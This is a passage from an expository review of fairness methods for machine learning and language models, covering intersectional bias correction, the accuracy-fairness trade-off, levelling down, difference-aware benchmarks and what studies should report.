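Neither Paraschou and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared gender pairs from different sources using the same training method and measure. An experiment could do so by training three copies of the same model, one each on gender pairs from BBQ, gender pairs from StereoSet and pairs unrelated to bias. For each attribute, it would count the "unknown", stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers to ambiguous and clear questions. This would separate a change in stereotyping from a change in caution, and both from the general effects of fine-tuning.

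### Training on several attributes at once

Because correcting gender can open an ethnicity gap, a developer might correct gender first and then ethnicity. Chand and colleagues suggest exploring a version of this that starts with the attributes most independent of the others. The four-group example shows how correcting in sequence can fail. After white women have improved to 85%, the developer could close the new ethnicity gap by raising Black men from 80% to 90%. Men would then average 82.5% and women 77.5%, so the original 5-point gender gap would return.

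Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to correcting attributes one at a time. Reweighting a dataset to balance it by race, for example, can undo an earlier reweighting by sex. They therefore applied each of their 11 methods to both attributes at once and measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served intersectional groups.

| Method | Scenarios with a smaller intersectional gap | Average change in the intersectional odds gap |
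|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 98.3% | −32.4% |
| FairMask | 93.3% | −34.9% |
| Reweighting | 90.0% | −25.7% |
| Equalized odds processing | 85.0% | −20.5% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 56.7% | −4.7% |
| Meta fair classifier | 28.3% | +202.4% |
| Reject option classification | 6.7% | +64.6% |

FairMask replaces each person's recorded sex or race with a prediction based on their other characteristics before the classifier makes its decision. The methods that did best at reducing the intersectional gap had mostly caused little spillover when they targeted one attribute. Of the 11 methods, the three that had caused the most spillover were among the four that least often reduced the gap. Including both attributes therefore does not fix an unsuitable method. Reject option classification, for example, had information about both attributes but made the gap worse in almost every scenario.

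A healthcare study by Wang and Yang, cited by Paraschou and colleagues, also found that correcting a predictive model for one attribute could increase disparities on others. Optimising for several attributes together produced more balanced improvements.

There is less evidence for language models. Xu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning generalised best when the training data covered all four kinds of bias, whereas DPO gained little from the extra coverage. They also tried giving each kind of bias equal weight in the combined data, which meant repeating the 319 religion examples to reach 2,127. The balanced data gave better results in 10 of 16 comparisons, but if balancing made no difference, it would still do at least that well 23% of the time by chance. The repeated examples may have added too little new information to help.

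A training set that covers several kinds of bias can also miss their intersections. For example, it can include many examples about women and many about Black people but none about Black women. Adding every combination becomes impractical because nine attributes with only two groups each define 512 intersectional groups, and testing each group with 100 cases would require 51,200 in total.

Developers can still test the combinations most relevant to their use. BBQ has 27,120 questions that combine race with either gender or socioeconomic status, but Paraschou and colleagues tested only its single-attribute categories. Running their trained models on the combined questions would show whether the gains for gender and ethnicity also held for Black women.

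## What narrower gaps cost in overall performance

Suppose a model answers cases about 1,000 patients, 800 from one group and 200 from another. It is right for 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one, so its overall accuracy is 88%. A developer could close the 10-point gap by levelling down, which means making the model worse for the larger group until it is right for only 80% of them too. Overall accuracy would then fall to 80%, with 80 more patients getting a wrong answer and nobody getting a better one.

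Further training might instead bring the groups to 88% and 84%, narrowing the gap to 4 points. The larger group would then have 16 fewer correct answers and the smaller group 8 more, so overall accuracy would fall by 0.8 points to 87.2%.

### The Pareto frontier

Suppose the developer can produce only these four models.

| Larger group | Smaller group | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 88.0% | 10 |
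| 88% | 84% | 87.2% | 4 |
| 86% | 81% | 85.0% | 5 |
| 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 0 |

The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which overall accuracy and the gap can't be improved without making the other worse. The 86/81 model is not on the frontier, because the 88/84 model is more accurate and has a smaller gap. A developer who starts from 86/81 can therefore improve both, but one who starts from 90/80 has to give up some accuracy to narrow the gap.

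The levelled-down model is also on this frontier, since no other model has a gap of zero. It would not be on a frontier that compared models by each group's accuracy, because the 90/80 model is as accurate for the smaller group and more accurate for the larger one. A study that plots only overall accuracy against the gap can therefore make levelling down look like a reasonable compromise.

Many training methods combine the two goals into one score, such as overall accuracy minus λ times the gap. The 90/80 model scores highest when λ is below 0.13, the 88/84 model when it is between 0.13 and 1.8, and the levelled-down model when it is above 1.8. A developer who raises λ to get a smaller gap may unintentionally end up with the levelled-down model.

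### When accuracy has to fall

A fairness condition can only narrow the developer's choice of models. If it rules out the most accurate one, the best remaining model will be less accurate, barring a tie. When Hardt and colleagues' method equalised the screening model's odds, accuracy fell from 80% to 75% in both groups.

How much accuracy falls depends on which fairness condition the model must meet. Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that the trade-off is a fact about the world wherever groups differ. They cite a proof by Menon and Williamson that a yes-or-no classifier can maximise both accuracy and fairness only if group membership and the true answer are independent. Their argument is about similar outcomes across groups, which is close to demographic parity. If 50% of one group and 20% of an equally large group are ill, a perfect model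 flags 50% and 20%. A model that flags the same share of both groups must misclassify at least 15% of all patients. Requiring equality of odds would not lower the perfect model's accuracy, because that model already satisfies it.

Cooper and colleagues, among others, argue that the conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from framing fairness as an optimisation problem, and that the two may generally agree. Poe and El Mestari reply that a framing can't create differences that already exist between groups. This is right for a model that has learned all it can from its data. But they also accept that unrepresentative samples and weak models can exaggerate a disparity, and fixing those faults improves accuracy while narrowing the gap. They count such fixes as ordinary machine learning, not fairness work, so part of the dispute is about terminology.

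There are several situations in which a narrower gap need not cost any accuracy:

- The model underfits one group, meaning that it has not yet learned patterns that its training data contain. This may be why EQPO, the reward-weighting method of Dai and colleagues, raised one model's accuracy while narrowing its gap in true positive rates.
- One group's data are missing or sparse. New examples might produce a 90/86 model in the example above, which beats the 88/84 model on accuracy with the same gap. The frontier itself has then moved.
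- The test uses counterfactual versions, which make the attribute and the answer independent, as Menon and Williamson's proof requires.

Measured accuracy can also fall when true accuracy has improved. If medical records omit some women's heart attacks, a model that correctly identifies them will be scored as wrong. A developer who trusts the records would conclude that making the model fairer had made it less accurate, even though patients benefit from the change.

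Nobody can search all of a language model's possible weights to find the frontier, so when accuracy falls, it is hard to tell whether the goals conflict or the training method was just poor.

### Min-max training on biographies

Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, proved a version of the trade-off for models that generate text or images. They measure a model's error for each group by how far its output is from real examples. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 0.10 for an easy group with 80% of the examples and 0.30 for a hard group with 20%. The lowest overall error is then 0.14. If the two errors may differ by at most 0.05, the easy group's error must rise to at least 0.25, because the hard group's can't fall below 0.30. The overall error is then at least 0.26.

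The proof suggests concentrating training on the worst-served group. Vérine and colleagues tested this min-max approach with LoRA on small Llama and Gemma models that write short Wikipedia-style biographies, roughly 75% of them about men. The training program keeps a running average of the loss for each gender. At each step, it updates the model using only the loss of the gender with the higher average. This is a blunter version of group DRO, which shifts weight between groups gradually.

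The table gives the two measures used to judge the results, precision and recall, as percentages before and after min-max training. Precision is the share of generated biographies that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real biographies that resemble something the model generates. For example, a model that writes convincing biographies only of footballers has high precision and low recall.

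| Model | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.7 → 54.8 | 76.9 → 74.3 | 77.0 → 77.1 | 65.6 → 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1 → 54.8 | 78.4 → 77.1 | 87.4 → 85.8 | 72.3 → 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 66.2 → 68.0 | 87.1 → 87.1 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 84.9 → 85.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 62.6 → 64.0 | 84.9 → 85.6 | 96.8 → 96.1 | 90.3 → 89.8 |

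Precision is higher for women and recall is higher for men. All eight gaps narrowed, but for different reasons. The pretrained Gemma model improved or held steady on every figure. In the 3B Llama model, three-quarters of the narrowing in the recall gap came from lower recall for men. In the 1B model, precision fell for both genders, and the gap narrowed only because precision fell more for women.

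The clearest case of levelling down comes from a face-generating image model in the same study. Its recall gap between men and women narrowed from 4.2 points to 0.2, but recall for men fell from 91.7% to 86.6%. Vérine and colleagues acknowledge this loss for the strongest group and describe such results as a redistribution of errors, but recall for women also fell, from 87.5% to 86.4%. Only precision for men improved, from 95.2% to 96.8%.

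The study calculates the combined gap differently for text and images. For text, the published figure is the sum of the precision gap and the recall gap, which fell for all four models. For images, it is the difference between the two groups' totals, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. If the image method is applied to the text results, the gap for the 1B Llama model widens from 9.7 to 11.8 points.

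Min-max training also did little better than reweighting on text. For the 3B Llama model, the combined text gap was 35.1 points with min-max training and 35.2 with reweighting. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, reweighting did better, with a gap of 27.1 points against 27.9 for min-max training. Vérine and colleagues repeated the measurements ten times, which accounts for noise in the measure but not for differences between training runs. The image experiment is decent evidence that a min-max method can level down, while the text experiment mostly shows small changes in both directions.

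### Fine-tuning on housing casenotes

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. Language models predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, from four levels: the street; another temporary place, such as a hospital; a shelter or transitional housing; and permanent supportive housing. The models received a written version of each client's record and, in some tests, a summary of the outreach workers' notes.

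The gap measure compares each group's true positive rate for a housing level with the overall rate for that level. It covers only correct predictions, so it is weaker than equality of odds.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B with summaries, not fine-tuned | 30.8% | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
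| Llama 70B with summaries, fine-tuned | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Random forest (a conventional classifier) | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Without summaries, fine-tuning tripled accuracy and widened the mean gap sixfold, which Lee and colleagues call a clear trade-off between performance and fairness. But the original model was less accurate than guessing at random among the four levels, and the models that had not been fine-tuned leaned towards predicting shelter. A model that predicted shelter for everyone would have a gap of exactly zero on this measure, so the small gap before fine-tuning does not show that the original model was fairer.

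With summaries, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 30.8% to 68.6% and reduced both gaps. The resulting model also beat the random forest on accuracy and both gaps. If these results hold up, they are a good example of a model that started well inside the frontier, where it could become more accurate and narrow the gaps at the same time.

The gain in accuracy from fine-tuning is far too large to be chance, but the sample is too small to be confident about the gaps. The test set was 15% of the clients, or about 71 people, and men outnumbered women by roughly four to one. With only about 14 women spread over four housing levels, one or two changed predictions could account for a large difference. When Lee and colleagues added a line to the prompt stressing the client's best housing before 2019, accuracy stayed at 68.6% but the largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470. They suggest that the hint upset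 the balance the model had learned between different facts, but a handful of clients could produce the same jump.

Lee and colleagues attribute the wider gaps after fine-tuning without summaries to the imbalance between men and women. They added synthetic records of women until there were 70% as many women as men, but this did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness. Synthetic records contain no new facts about women, so data from more real women might still help.

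### The objection to levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods reach equality by making every group worse off, or by worsening results for the better-served groups. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group whose cancers it detects best, without diagnosing any patient in the other group sooner.

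In moral philosophy, Derek Parfit raised the objection against the view that only equality matters. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, illustrates it with two people whose levels of well-being are 2 and 1 in one outcome and 1 and 1 in another. The second outcome is more equal, so it would have to be better if only equality mattered, but it is worse for one person and better for nobody.

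Most egalitarians reply that they value well-being too. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world in which only some people are, but does not conclude that anyone should be blinded, because "Equality is not all that matters." Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, notes that egalitarians must still grant that levelling down makes things better in one respect. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for badly off people, deny that it improves anything.

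Temkin's reply works only if equality has a limited weight, and Gustafsson argues that on one natural measure of inequality the limit is close to zero. Suppose one person is at level 2 and everyone else is at level 1. If inequality is the sum of the differences between all pairs of people, it grows with the population, while levelling down always takes one unit from one person. In a large enough population, even a tiny weight on equality would favour levelling down. Measures that average the differences avoid this.

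The fairness penalties used in training have a similar problem. The score from earlier was overall accuracy minus λ times the gap. If the better-served group makes up a share s of the patients, lowering its accuracy by 1 point lowers overall accuracy by s points and narrows the gap by 1 point. Levelling down therefore raises the score whenever λ is greater than s. That threshold is 0.8 if the better-served group makes up 80% of patients, and only 0.05 if it makes up 5%.

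Multiplying the gap by 2s(1 − s), where s is one group's share of the patients, turns it into an average difference between pairs of patients. If the penalty's weight λ is 0.5 or less, making the better-served group worse off then never improves the penalised score, whatever the sizes of the groups. But the penalty becomes very weak when the worse-served group is small, and small groups are often the ones a developer is trying to help.

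Egalitarians can better defend lowering one group's advantage in settings where people compete, because doing so benefits the other group. If a hiring model is too generous to men, making it less generous frees interviews for women. In diagnosis, missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another patient. One could still argue that a public hospital owes its patients equal service whatever the consequences, but the hospital would then have to justify the extra missed cancers to the patients who had them.

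Several rules are meant to protect the worse-served group without levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level, such as detecting 85% of cancers. A min-max rule compares models only by how well they serve their worst-served group, so it neither rewards nor forbids levelling down. In the example, the 90/80 and 80/80 models tie because the worst group is at 80% in both. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a stricter version that breaks the tie, under which a developer never selects a model if another group could do better without making the worst-off group worse off. It also warns that minimum levels can lead to levelling down again if the aim is to equalise the share of people who reach them, since that share could fall in every group.

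*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. If the baselines are the accuracies before training, 90% for the larger group and 80% for the smaller, this rule also excludes the model with accuracies of 88% and 84%, because the larger group loses 2 points. A baseline of 87% for the larger group would allow it. The developer still has to decide how much accuracy one group may lose for the other's gain, but must state that limit openly as a number.

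### When the attribute matters to the answer

Sometimes the right answer depends on the group, and a model trained to ignore group membership will then make mistakes. The World Health Organization, for example, defines anaemia as a haemoglobin level below 13 grams per decilitre for men and below 12 for women who are not pregnant, so a level of 12.5 indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman.

Suppose a training set has 100 men and 100 women with a haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL, and correctly labels the men anaemic and the women healthy. A program adds a counterfactual copy of each case with the sex changed and the label kept the same. The set now contains 100 men labelled anaemic and 100 labelled healthy, and the same for women. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of 50% for both sexes. This removes the gap between the sexes, but accuracy on real patients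 at this level drops from 100% to 50%. A metric that counts how often the answer changes when the sex is swapped would also rate the original model as maximally biased on these cases, even though every change is correct.

Leaving out cases about pregnancy and women's health, as Benkirane and colleagues did, reduces this danger but doesn't exclude cases like anaemia. A clinician could instead mark the cases in which sex affects the answer and correct the label on each copy. The pairs would then teach the model both when sex matters and when it doesn't.

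Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models can make this distinction. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by always treating groups the same. They then built eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. The groups differ in a way that matters in only half of the questions. One such question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which American law allows.

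They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers where the groups differ / all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = correct answers where the groups differ / (those answers + cases of treating equal groups differently)

Suppose a model correctly answers 700 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly treats the groups differently in 300 of 1,000 questions where they don't. Its difference awareness is 0.7, and so is its contextual awareness, since 700 of the 1,000 distinctions it drew were correct. If a correction makes the model less likely to distinguish between groups, these counts might fall to 400 and 100. Difference awareness would then fall to 0.4, while contextual awareness would rise to 0.8 (400 of 500). An ordinary bias benchmark would register only the improvement from 300 to 100.

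Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures of difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The researchers then added four debiasing prompts to three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts made models choose one group instead of denying asylum to both. Some models reversed correct answers. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation answered that neither sex was after being told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference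 awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

This evidence comes from prompting, and fine-tuning might behave differently. Training examples can include both kinds of question, whereas a general instruction to ignore protected characteristics doesn't identify the exceptions. But fine-tuning only on pairs with identical answers leaves out the exceptions too, and it also changes the model's weights. The benchmarks don't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so a developer of a clinical model would need to write a separate set of questions.

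### What a study has to report

For two groups, the gap and overall accuracy together show who gained and who lost. If m is overall accuracy, g is the gap and s is the better-served group's share of the cases, then

accuracy of the better-served group = m + (1 − s) × g

accuracy of the worse-served group = m − s × g

If overall accuracy (m) is 88%, the gap (g) is 10 points and the larger group's share (s) is 0.8, the larger group's accuracy is 90% and the smaller group's is 80%. If a study then reports that the gap closed and overall accuracy is 85%, both groups must be at 85%, so the smaller group gained 5 points and the larger one lost 5. If overall accuracy is 80% instead, the developer has levelled down, because the larger group lost 10 points and the smaller one gained nothing. With more than two groups, overall accuracy and a single range aren't enough to work out each group's accuracy,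 so the study has to list them. The clinical fine-tuning study reported neither overall accuracy nor accuracy by group.

Accuracy alone can also understate the loss in performance. In their tests of conventional classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that correcting for two attributes instead of one barely changed the loss of accuracy but roughly doubled the effect on the F1 score. A clinical study should therefore report missed cases and false alarms for each group alongside accuracy.

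Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every task, so a model trained to give fairer answers to multiple-choice questions might become worse at summarising records or calculating a dose. A test of the trained task would not reveal this, and the biography and housing studies measured performance only on the trained task. Chand and colleagues found signs of wider damage, as many of the interventions they tested left models less able to tell a sensible continuation of a sentence from an irrelevant one.

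An unrelated test has to be large enough to detect a modest decline. If the model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after training, and 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, its true accuracy could still have declined by almost 2 points even if the measured score stays the same. The study should also test a control model, fine-tuned on the same cases without the fairness method, because only the difference between the two models can be attributed to narrowing the gap.
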